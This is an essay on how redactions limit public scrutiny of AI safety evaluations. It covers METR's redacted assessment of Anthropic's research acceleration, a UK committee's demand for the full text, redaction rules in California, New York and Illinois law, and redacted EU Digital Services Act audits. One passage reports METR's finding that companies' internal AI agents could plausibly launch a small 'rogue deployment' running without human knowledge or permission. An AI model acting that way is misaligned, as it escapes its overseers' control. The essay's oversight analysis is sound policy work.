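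METR used both of its rights at the top of the report. It could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic had redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR recorded this reason without endorsing it, whereas in the pilot it had told readers that it agreed with the redactions.

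The report also has a table of important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny's list of items METR saw but could not describe publicly includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The table is a partial redaction log, arranged by type of evidence instead of by place in the text. It does not give the length of each gap or a separate reason for it. METR says that the table and notes in the text together describe every redaction important to its conclusions. A reader who trusts METR therefore knows that the list of important gaps is complete, which black bars alone cannot show. Some descriptions are vague because METR found that explaining certain redactions clearly would have revealed what they covered.

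METR found no obvious obstacle that would stop Anthropic's research from speeding up further over the next year, which is among its most consequential findings. Possible obstacles include a shortage of computing power for experiments, or research decisions that AI still makes badly. Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks, so the public can see METR's conclusion but not which obstacles METR considered or why it dismissed them.

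Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the redacted case for acceleration is stronger than the published one. He may be right, since METR found the redacted evidence more informative. But METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to put it together. Informative evidence can raise or lower an estimate, or widen its range. METR's statement shows that its conclusions depend on the redacted evidence, but not that another expert would draw the same conclusions from it.

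An attestation works better for a plain fact than for a judgement. If METR had written that a hidden figure was below 2, readers would need to trust only its honesty and arithmetic. When the evidence is ambiguous, they must also trust its scientific judgement. Ajeya Cotra of METR wanted to make that kind of trust unnecessary. She cites METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face as a better example, writing that anyone who read that report carefully could interpret the findings about as well as she could. METR conceded that readers of the Anthropic assessment had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

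### A number that stayed private

In one case METR told readers what Anthropic's public wording had left out. The August risk report gave the speedup only as less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the version METR read in private had a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

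The public wording was consistent with that central estimate, but the more precise figure matters because Anthropic's own safety policy refers to a "dramatic acceleration" of research. Cotra, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, thought based on the METR report and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. Publishing a rounded figure would have shown the public that the company was at or near its own threshold, while revealing almost nothing to competitors about how to train a model.

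Anthropic also narrowed the scope of METR's work. The plan included a check of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. Bot Mutiny reports that METR disclosed this change. A redaction statement would not have revealed it, because there was no passage to redact. The Yellow Book calls for government auditors to report such constraints, but no law required METR to do so.

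### From a footnote to a summary statement

Over the previous fifteen months, METR's statements about redactions had become more prominent and more candid about their limits. In the GPT-5 report of August 2025, METR included a note on independence, with a footnote about redactions, and assured readers there that its conclusions were unaffected. The report did not list what was missing. Lucas Sato gave that list in an online comment, where he referred readers back to the note for the assurance.

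METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved what METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made one highly robust. In the redaction summary statement, which had moved to the top of the page by May 2026, METR told readers that the companies had redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the text noted it.

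No company had the right to approve the public report, which METR considered a meaningful improvement on earlier contracts. But METR also explained that its reassuring statement guaranteed little. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. The companies removed several interesting supporting details, but METR did not issue a "qualified" statement, its term for one that warns readers of important gaps. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, partly to preserve its relations with the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it thought neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

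The larger gap in the May report is unmarked, because METR let each company leave the exercise silently at any point before the company approved the release of its information. Readers know of the four companies that stayed, but cannot know whether a fifth began the process, disliked what METR was finding, and left. METR disclosed this rule, so readers can allow for that possibility. The rule probably made it easier to recruit companies for a first attempt, but as a permanent arrangement it would let the company with the most to hide leave without readers knowing it had taken part.

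Companies have also had the power to edit assessments, which no redaction statement can describe well. On September 1, 2026, METR (2026) published a short assessment of the research abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text for the system card, the document a developer releases with a new model. Readers can infer from the sign-off that METR found the final wording acceptable, but not how it differed from the draft.

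On October 14 METR published its general approach to risk assessment, which its two November reports cite as the basis for the right to disclose redactions and how important they are. Anthropic set out its own position the next day in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It announced that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. It was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should have expertise and be independent, which rules out, for example, holding equity in the company they assess.

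Anthropic explained there that it needed evaluators because it could not publish everything relevant to safety. Some of the information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power or training, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this information instead and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks. Three weeks later METR published its conclusions and a description of the evidence, but Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence. Anthropic had largely kept its promise to give evaluators access but fell well short of its promise that they would share evidence.

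### The House of Commons asks for the full text

The redactions soon drew the attention of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of British members of parliament (MPs). The committee had questioned staff from Anthropic and three other AI companies on October 13, and it published a report on AI safety on November 18. On November 27 its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland. According to Faisal's summary of the letter, Byrne asked for the unredacted METR report or the missing material in some other form, along with the basis for each redaction, by December 4.

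White (2026) refused that day, writing that Anthropic could provide neither the full report nor the omitted material because the information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. She accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing. She also wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, had made a similar concession on X in November.

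This is an unusually frank admission from an auditee, but White gave one reason for all the redactions when Byrne had asked for the basis of each. The reason is easy to accept for a training technique or an estimate of algorithmic progress. It is harder to judge for the analysis of bottlenecks, some of which might concern staffing or chip supply and be of little use to a rival. Without separate reasons, the committee cannot tell which redactions protect a method and which reflect only a preference for privacy.

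The reply also treats commercial sensitivity, a reason against publication, as a reason against confidential disclosure. Byrne (2026) objected the same day that commercial sensitivity does not prevent a company from showing material in confidence to a parliamentary committee. He requested a copy on those terms by December 11. He added that White's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition with each other ahead of public safety.

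Anthropic could answer that every additional reader makes a leak more likely, and that eleven MPs and their staff would add many. That would be more a reason to negotiate how they read the report, perhaps in a supervised room without copies, than a reason to refuse. White did not make this argument in her first letter, a reply to a broader request. As of December 5, six days before the deadline, Anthropic had not published an answer to the second request.

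Byrne phrased his second letter as a request and cited no power to compel an answer. The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would turn the request into a legal order, and Mowshowitz supports the proposal. He would have liked fewer redactions, but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all. These two positions are consistent, because an agreement between METR and Anthropic about what the public may read does not determine what a legislature may read.

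### Who should decide

Anthropic has a good case for making the redaction decisions itself. It knows best which figures would save a competitor months of work, and it bears the loss if one is published by mistake. It can lift a needless redaction later but cannot take back a published secret. Anthropic also gave METR access voluntarily, and might have shown it fewer numbers had METR demanded the final say over publication. The public would then have lost a report whose main conclusion stayed in the published text even though it was uncomfortable for the company.

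Anthropic could strengthen the case for redaction by appealing to safety. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for AI companies to slow down together, and publishing ways to speed up AI research works against that aim. On this view, the methods are hazardous information as well as trade secrets. The argument holds for methods but is weaker for summary figures and forecasts, from which a rival could learn that something is possible but not how to do it. It gives almost no reason to keep information from readers who do not build AI.

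The main problem with letting the auditee decide what to redact is that it judges its own case, and these terms limit it only to redacting non-public information. Readers also cannot reliably discount its bias, because they cannot be sure whether it would prefer a high or a low estimate of acceleration. A low estimate might calm regulators, while a high one might please investors in the company, which listed on the Nasdaq that November.

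METR could decide what to redact instead. It knows which evidence its conclusions rest on, so it can tell which redactions would mislead readers and which would do no harm. It has no competing product and relies on donations. It also has experience keeping secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it under a codename.

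A company might still worry about losing control of its secrets. In May 2026, attackers probed METR's public systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. In March, attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models. METR (2026) believes they obtained no sensitive information in either incident, but regarded both as near-misses. These incidents are mainly evidence about how an evaluator stores secrets, and less about whether it can judge which ones to publish. However, METR is also less able than Anthropic to estimate how much a training statistic would help a rival.

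The deeper problem is that evaluators depend on companies for access. An evaluator that overrules a company on publication may not be invited back, and METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. A reader commented under METR's May report that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. One member of the assessment team had also discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. This is a sensible precaution against individual bias, but an internal review can't check for a conflict that the whole organisation shares.

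A regulator could demand the full text from every developer without waiting for an invitation, compare their claims of secrecy, and notice when one company withheld what another had published without harm. Regulators already receive full audit reports under the European Union's Digital Services Act. Anthropic's own proposals strengthen the case for a regulator. White told the committee that Amodei had that week called for legislation with a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems help to build better ones. Enforcing such a limit would require measurements much like those Anthropic had removed from METR's report.

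But Britain has no such regulator. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's rules, including the lack of legal powers over access to models and the lack of independent verification of safety claims. The government's AI Security Institute tests models, but it depends on companies' cooperation. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute in September. The committee adds that most of the firms developing the most advanced models have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond British jurisdiction. A regulator without power over the company could only write letters, as Byrne is doing now.

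Even a regulator with full powers might read everything, agree with the company and tell the public nothing. Readers would then have to take its decision on trust too, though the regulator would answer to an elected government and not depend on the company's goodwill.

Anthropic knows its own secrets, so it is reasonable to let it propose redactions, with a reason for each. But it should not make the final decision, because the harm it describes comes from rivals reading the text, and an outside body could settle disputed passages in confidence. METR is best placed to tell that body which passages are needed to support its conclusions. The committee could do part of that body's job if Anthropic grants Byrne's second request. Its members could not redo METR's analysis, but they could question METR's staff while looking at the missing figures, then tell the public whether Anthropic's single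 reason applied to everything it removed.

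## California's and New York's rules on redacted safety disclosures

Anthropic has its headquarters in California, where the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 1, 2026. The act requires AI developers to publish certain safety documents and lets them redact those documents on a short list of grounds. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, now very similar, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Neither law would have governed the redactions in METR's November report, because both redaction clauses cover only documents that a developer publishes to meet its own legal duties.

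### The redaction clause in SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", defined as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

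A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The act defines these as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through a single incident such as an AI-assisted biological attack. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. The report must give basic facts such as the release date and supported languages, and large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.

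In either document, a developer may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The word "necessary" should prevent a developer from blacking out a page to protect one number on it. A developer that redacts must describe "the character and justification of the redaction", but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

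"Character" presumably means the kind of content removed, and "justification" the reason for removing it. A developer that follows the clause therefore gives readers something close to a redaction log. The developer does not have to state the length of each redaction, say whether the missing text is material, or have anyone outside the company read that text.

The clause is also easy to get around. The developer writes the document, so if it wants to avoid questions, it has reason to use vague wording instead of redacting. Suppose an internal assessment found that a model gave usable help with seven of ten steps in making a toxin. The developer must explain the redaction if it puts that sentence in its transparency report with the number blacked out, but not if it writes only that the model showed "some relevant capability", because then it has redacted nothing. The law requires only a summary,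 so the vague version is probably lawful unless it is materially misleading.

### Who can read the removed text

SB 53 does not entitle any state body to see the unredacted text. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The redaction clause covers only published documents, so developers cannot use it to redact these confidential summaries. But developers write the summaries themselves, and the act does not give the office a right to see the full assessments.

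Only the state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty. In a lawsuit, the Attorney General could ask the court to order the developer to produce the full text, which is presumably one purpose of the five-year rule. But it is hard to find grounds to sue before anyone in the state government has seen the redacted text.

An employee could supply those grounds. SB 53 forbids a developer from silencing or punishing staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act and report it to the Attorney General. These employees may be among the few people who have read both the redacted and unredacted versions of a document. This could be the act's most practical check on redactions, although it depends on an employee being willing to risk their career over a redaction.

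The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to incur it. Violations include failing to publish "a compliant document". Publishing a framework full of needless redactions arguably counts as such a failure, but the act does not specify whether it does, or whether twenty bad redactions in one document would be one violation or twenty. Smaller frontier developers must follow the redaction rules but face no penalty under the act. Failing to keep the unredacted text is also not on the list of violations.

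California had earlier considered giving the state more access. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year and keep an unredacted copy of the audit report that the Attorney General could request. According to a later analysis by the California Legislature, the bill would also have created a new state agency and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The veto is therefore weak evidence that Newsom objected to the audit itself. The bill he did sign, SB 53, has no audit requirement. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened SB 53.

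### New York's two versions

New York's act originally gave the state a right to see nearly the full text of a large developer's "safety and security protocol". Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025, and AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, preserves it. The developer had to publish the protocol with appropriate redactions. On request, it also had to show the protocol to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division with only the redactions required by federal law, so it could not cite trade secrecy to withhold text from them as it could with the public.

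That version offered readers less, because developers did not have to describe or justify their redactions. But it forbade large developers from knowingly making materially misleading omissions in these documents, a rule that might have covered the vague summary about the toxin. Developers also had to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat their tests.

Hochul signed the bill on the understanding that the legislature would change it. She objected in a memorandum that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). On March 27, 2026, she signed the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which repealed the original article and replaced it with one modelled on California's SB 53. The new redaction clause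 matches California's almost word for word.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as signed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, legal compliance | Trade secrets, public safety, employee or customer privacy, legal restrictions on release | Same as SB 53 |
| Explanation to readers | Required | Not required | Required |
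| Unredacted text kept for | Five years | Deployment plus five years | Five years |
| State access to unredacted text | No stated right | On request, except where federal law requires redaction | No stated right |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

New Yorkers now get an explanation of each redaction, but their government has lost the right to check it. This seems like a poor trade, because a developer can write a plausible explanation for almost any redaction, and the explanation is much more useful if someone in a position to object can compare it with the redacted text.

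New York's amended act is still slightly stronger than California's SB 53. It requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each required subject, whereas SB 53 requires only a description of how the developer approaches it. New York also put a new office in its Department of Financial Services in charge of the act and authorised it to make rules. DWT notes that California did not give its own agency such broad power. The act mentions that the rules could require developers to send their frameworks to the office, but it does not specify whether the office could demand unredacted copies. If the office tried to, developers could argue that the legislature had considered such a right and removed it.

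The office made its first full-time hire in September 2026, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). That month Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposed that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. More officials could then read what New York receives, but under the law's current text New York does not receive the redacted parts of a framework.

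### Federal opposition

The federal government may yet block both laws. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against state regulation of AI, and The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) described California as the state hardest hit. The order does not itself suspend either act, but it directs federal agencies to challenge state laws they consider too burdensome, and DWT thinks the California and New York acts could be prime targets. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that two members of Congress, one from each party, have also drafted a bill that would bar states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models and would instead require federal disclosures about catastrophic risk.

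The developer xAI has sued over a separate California law on disclosing what goes into training data. A district court refused to block that law, and California has asked the appeals court to uphold the refusal, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The case does not involve SB 53, but a ruling for xAI could encourage challenges to other disclosure laws.

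On November 17, 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI unit to enforce the state's RAISE Act. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* reports that large developers can already register with the new office.

### The trade-secrets objection

Two weeks before Newsom signed SB 53, Hattingh (2025) argued in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* that developers could use trade secrecy to escape the scrutiny such laws were meant to create. He examined bills in California, New York, Michigan and Illinois. Under American law, almost any information can be a trade secret if the company keeps it secret and the secrecy gives it commercial value. Even the fact that a developer has achieved a particular capability might qualify, and that is often what readers of a safety document most want to know.

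The definition creates two problems. First, a valid trade secret may be essential to judging the risk. Hattingh gives the example of a new, efficient safety test that a competitor could copy from a description of its basic idea. The developer could lawfully redact the whole procedure, leaving readers unable to judge whether the test was any good. Second, a developer may use an arguable trade secret claim to redact information it wants to hide for a less respectable reason. Courts usually decide whether something is a trade secret only when somebody litigates, so doubtful claims stand if there is no way to contest redactions.

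He proposed a remedy for each. Developers should not be able to redact information as a trade secret if the public needs it to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks, though they could still redact it for public safety or national security. They should also have to submit their redactions and reasons to the Attorney General, who could challenge a claim after hearing from the company and considering other ways to disclose the substance. Federal chemical regulation already requires companies to substantiate such claims with evidence.

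Hattingh also saw urgency because, if states defer to AI companies' secrecy claims now, the companies may later argue that they had come to rely on that deference. The US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property, and courts treat trade secrets as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not publish pesticide data that Monsanto had submitted under a promise of secrecy, but could publish data submitted after the law changed and the promise lapsed. In 2002 a federal appeals court protected the ingredients of Philip Morris's cigarettes even without an explicit promise, because tobacco companies had historically been allowed to keep them secret.

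The final texts support most of this criticism. Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act contains a public-interest exception or a procedure for contesting redactions. Hattingh had counted New York's access to the full text as a partial safeguard, but the March amendment removed that access. He was wrong that all four bills required developers to explain their redactions, because the New York text that Hochul signed had no such requirement, but the amendment added one.

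He did overstate developers' freedom when he described them as entitled to redact whatever they consider necessary. Both laws permit redactions that *are* necessary, and a court could disagree with the developer about which ones are. Both also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose a framework promises an outside review of every model before release, and the developer redacts the next sentence, which exempts models used only inside the company. The visible promise would then be misleading, even if the developer called the exemption a trade secret. The developer could still defend itself by showing that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. In practice, though, a developer can reasonably expect that no official will compare the redacted and unredacted versions.

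### The case for broad redaction

Developers have good reasons to want broad power to redact, since competitors and people planning an attack can also read a published framework. Hattingh himself accepts that AI companies hold extremely valuable secrets and that there are strong reasons for the law to protect them.

Giving the state a copy also carries some risk. SB 53 exempts incident reports, assessments of internal use and employees' reports from California's public-records law, but the exemption does not mention unredacted frameworks. If legislators gave the state a right to see those frameworks without extending the exemption, a company could have to fight records requests for its secrets. The legislature could prevent this by adding a clause to the exemption or by letting officials inspect the text without keeping a copy, so the risk is more a reason to draft the law carefully than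 to deny access.

The most persuasive argument against tighter redaction rules is that developers might respond by writing less. If any redaction could lead to a dispute with the Attorney General, a cautious company would leave the sensitive sentence out of its first draft. Readers would then lose both the sentence and the explanation for its removal. A generous redaction right at least gives the company some reason to write a full document and mark what it removes. However, this argument depends on the law letting developers choose the level of detail. A legislature could weaken it by specifying what a framework must contain, as New York began to do with the words "in detail". *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends a lighter approach, arguing that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

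### Useful and useless justifications

SB 53 does not require any agency to collect or review redactions, so there is no official record of how developers use the redaction clause. Anthropic's risk reports show how one large developer explains redactions voluntarily, though they are not the frameworks that SB 53 requires.

By SB 53's standard, the footnote labels in the Opus 4.6 report, such as "intellectual property protection", give only a thin justification and barely describe the character of the redacted text. METR would have called one of those passages commercially sensitive instead, which would matter under the statute because it lists trade secrets, but not commercial sensitivity, as a ground for redaction. The entry "Appendix redacted" in the February 2026 Risk Report gives neither a subject nor a reason. The summary that Anthropic added to the 2025 pilot at METR's suggestion comes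 closer to describing the character of the removed material.

An invented example shows how much a developer could say without giving away a secret. Suppose its framework describes a filter that removes dangerous biology papers from training data, and sets a target of removing 95% of them. The developer redacts the next two sentences. It could explain the gap like this:

> Redacted to protect trade secrets and public safety.

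Or it could write:

> We removed two sentences, about 40 words. They give the filter's settings and the share of dangerous papers it removed in our latest test. A competitor could use the settings to copy the filter. The share was below the 95% target.

The short version could be used to redact any paragraph in the document. From the long version, readers learn that the filter missed its target, and they can ask why the developer withheld the share when only the settings would help a competitor. Both laws require roughly what is in the second and third sentences of the long version, which describe the missing text and give a reason for removing it. Neither law expressly requires the length of the gap or the last sentence, from which readers learn that the redaction is material.

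Developers can explain less about redactions made for security. A developer with a vulnerability in its monitoring software should not describe how the vulnerability works, but it could usually say that the redacted passage concerns an unfixed weakness in monitoring. If even that would help an attacker, both laws allow the developer to say less.

### Redacted audits in Illinois

Illinois has gone further than either state by requiring audits, under an act that Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. Large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary of the act, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The auditor reports on whether the developer met its duties concerning its framework, assesses the developer's internal controls and recommends improvements.

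The WSGR Data Advisor, another law firm's publication, notes that developers must give auditors unredacted versions of the materials they publish under the act. An auditor could therefore compare the published and unredacted versions of a framework, as METR did with Anthropic's pilot report.

But the developer then redacts the auditor's report, on the same grounds as in California. It publishes the redacted version with a summary of the findings and sends that version to the state's Attorney General and emergency management agency. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. DLA Piper found no provision that explicitly entitles any state body to read it. The bill that Hattingh examined in 2025 would have let the Attorney General request the full text of a developer's safety protocol. Under the enacted law, an official who doubts a redaction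 in an audit report may have to ask the developer for the full text.

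## Redacted audit reports under the EU's Digital Services Act and AI Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires the largest online platforms to undergo an independent audit every year and publish the report. A platform that removes anything from the published report must send the authorities the complete version, even if they do not ask for it. That version works as a sealed annex, which a regulator or other trusted body holds but does not publish.

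These rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The audits include recommender systems, the software that decides which posts, videos or products each user sees, so the auditors examine some AI in everyday use.

### From the audit to the public version

Under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, the platform hires the auditor and pays for the audit. The auditor must have no conflict of interest, and its fee may not depend on the result. The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises. The auditor then rates the platform's compliance "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and recommends changes unless the rating is positive. Within a month of receiving recommendations, the platform must adopt an implementation report, in which it explains what it will do about them or why it will not follow them.

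Article 42 requires the platform to send the reports without undue delay to the European Commission, which enforces these rules, and to the Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator where the platform has its EU base. The platform must publish them within three months of receiving the audit report. X's second audit report is dated September 1, 2025 (X, 2025), so the public version was due around the start of December.

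The text of Article 42 in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* lets a platform remove information if it considers that publication might do any of four things:

- disclose confidential information of the platform or its users
- cause significant vulnerabilities in the security of the service
- undermine public security
- harm users.

The words "considers" and "might" give the platform more discretion to redact than California's law does, which permits only necessary redactions. But the platform must send the complete report to the Commission and the coordinator and explain why it removed the information.

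European Commission guidance asks platforms to black out text instead of deleting it, because "silent redactions" obscure whether and where something is missing. The article itself does not require platforms to mark what they remove. The guidance also says that the statement of reasons must justify each redaction. A platform that claims confidentiality has to show that few people know the information, that disclosure could cause serious harm, and that the interest in secrecy deserves protection when weighed against the public interest in publication. The last condition resembles a materiality test, but it applies only to confidentiality claims. The Commission may treat unjustified redactions as an infringement of the act.

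The guidance also lets platforms paraphrase confidential text when absolutely necessary. Readers can learn more from a paraphrase than from a black bar. But if the platform does not mark the paraphrase, readers cannot distinguish the platform's wording from the auditor's.

California and New York require developers to explain redactions to the public but do not expressly give the state a right to see the removed text. Under Article 42 of the DSA, officials receive both the removed text and the platform's reasons for removing it, but the platform does not have to publish those reasons.

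### What X and Google withheld

X's first audit report, FTI Consulting's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), omits the auditors' names and contact details at the start. These omissions protect individuals and withhold little that readers need. In the summary of findings that follows, FTI openly criticizes X. It found that X appeared to treat verified accounts and those with large followings differently from others. FTI also could not gather enough evidence to judge whether X handled reports of illegal content promptly and objectively.

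The second audit is harder to assess. In the public version of BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), many descriptions of tests omit the person BDO questioned, the document it inspected or the sample it chose. For example, BDO rated X's protection of minors "positive" partly because of a check that no accounts were active for users under 13. The public version omits what BDO selected for this check, so readers cannot tell whether it looked at one account or thousands. An appendix on sampling gives no sample sizes. None of the four grounds seems to cover a sample size, and any explanation is in a statement that only officials can read.

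BDO's contract with X is also missing, replaced by a page marked "[CONFIDENTIAL]". Such contracts can limit what an auditor will assess. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) describes a service agreement in Facebook's published audit under which the accounting firm EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. This helps explain why EY copied the act's wording as its test of compliance and added Facebook's own definitions of terms such as "promptly". Readers of X's second audit cannot check whether BDO accepted a similar limit.

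BDO also rated X "positive" on the redaction rule. The three procedures it lists concern whether X had submitted and published its reports on time. BDO lists no procedure for comparing redacted passages with the originals or reading a statement of reasons. The rating therefore gives readers little assurance about the redactions, even though it appears to cover them.

Google (2025) published the second-round audit of its Google Play app store under the label "Non-Confidential Version". Readers can tell from the label alone that a fuller version may exist, but not where the two versions differ.

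Platforms must also publish their own risk assessments, under the same redaction rule. DSA Observatory's *DSA risk assessment reports* found blacked-out blocks in the first-round assessments of TikTok and X, while most other companies seemed to have published theirs in full, "or at least without clearly marked omissions". A report without black bars may therefore be complete, or it may have had text removed without any marking.

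Platforms have not generally used redaction to hide a bad overall rating. Compact's *From regulation to reality* counted negative opinions for 18 of the 19 platforms in the first round. These opinions are less damning than they sound, because a negative conclusion on a single obligation makes the whole opinion negative. Still, it is an advantage of the law that readers can see bad ratings, since it fixes the possible ratings and requires publication.

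### Obligations that the auditors skipped

The largest gaps in the first audits were provisions that the auditors did not audit, rather than redactions. Holznagel lists 14 such provisions in EY's audit of Facebook and six in KPMG's audit of TikTok. The Commission was investigating the platforms under these provisions, and EY argued that the Commission might hold significant contrary evidence that EY had not seen. Holznagel replies that a platform's right under the act to redact the public report does not excuse an auditor from doing the work. EY had not cited sensitive information as a reason for leaving out the provisions, and it reported that Facebook had cooperated fully.

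Recommender systems also received little scrutiny. EY, KPMG and Deloitte each stated that they expressed no opinion on the design, operation and monitoring of algorithmic systems. Readers know about these omissions because the auditors declared them. The Commission's complete copy has the same omissions, since even a sealed annex contains only what somebody wrote down.

Unlike the other auditors, FTI issued negative conclusions on how X assessed and reduced risks to society even though the Commission was investigating the same obligations. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these points and then replaced FTI with BDO. BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors to withhold conclusions in many cases where the Commission is investigating. BDO followed that advice for ten provisions,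 including the main ones on risk assessment. It fully tested 51 of the 75 requirements in its audit. For another 14, nothing it could test had happened during the period, so it examined only how X had designed its procedures.

X was free to change auditors, and some other EU audit rules require companies to do so periodically. Its motive for switching is not public. X said it rejected the recommendations because of the open investigation and the risk that the Commission might later disagree with FTI. Still, a platform that can choose its next auditor has less need to redact, because it can influence what the auditor writes. Of the 19 platforms that had published two rounds of audits by the end of November 2025, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors. Albert also notes that researchers struggled to work out from the reports which methods and evidence the auditors had used. Gaps like those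 in BDO's test descriptions make this harder.

### Has the Commission challenged a redaction?

The best evidence comes from the case of a journalist who asked the Commission for X's 2023 risk assessment in September 2023, two weeks after X had submitted it. The Commission refused, first to protect X's commercial interests and later also its own investigation. He complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions but cannot overrule them. X published a redacted version on November 27, 2024, the deadline for doing so, and the journalist objected that "key parts" were missing.

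The European Ombudsman asked whether anyone checks such redactions. The European Commission replied in March 2025 that it examines the public version of each risk assessment and substantively assesses whether the platform has removed too much. It did not say what it had concluded about X's redactions. The Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access*, issued in November 2025, presumed that the Commission had assessed them, but noted that it had not shared the assessment, which therefore "could not be reviewed". The Ombudsman asked the Commission to consider the report passage by passage, including the parts X had removed, and to explain anything it still withheld.

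The European Commission declined, stating only in its final reply that it "has not contested" the information X withheld. That could mean that officials read every redacted passage and agreed with X, that they had doubts but other priorities, or that nobody looked closely.

The same reply makes the first reading harder to accept. The Commission argued against releasing unpublished assessments partly because, if a platform did not respond to a consultation, officials would have to decide for themselves which passages might endanger security or harm users. Officials have to make much the same judgement when they check a platform's redactions. The Commission could fairly answer that reviewing a platform's reasons is easier than working without them, but the Ombudsman pointed out that EU institutions must assess a document themselves even when its author has given them a view.

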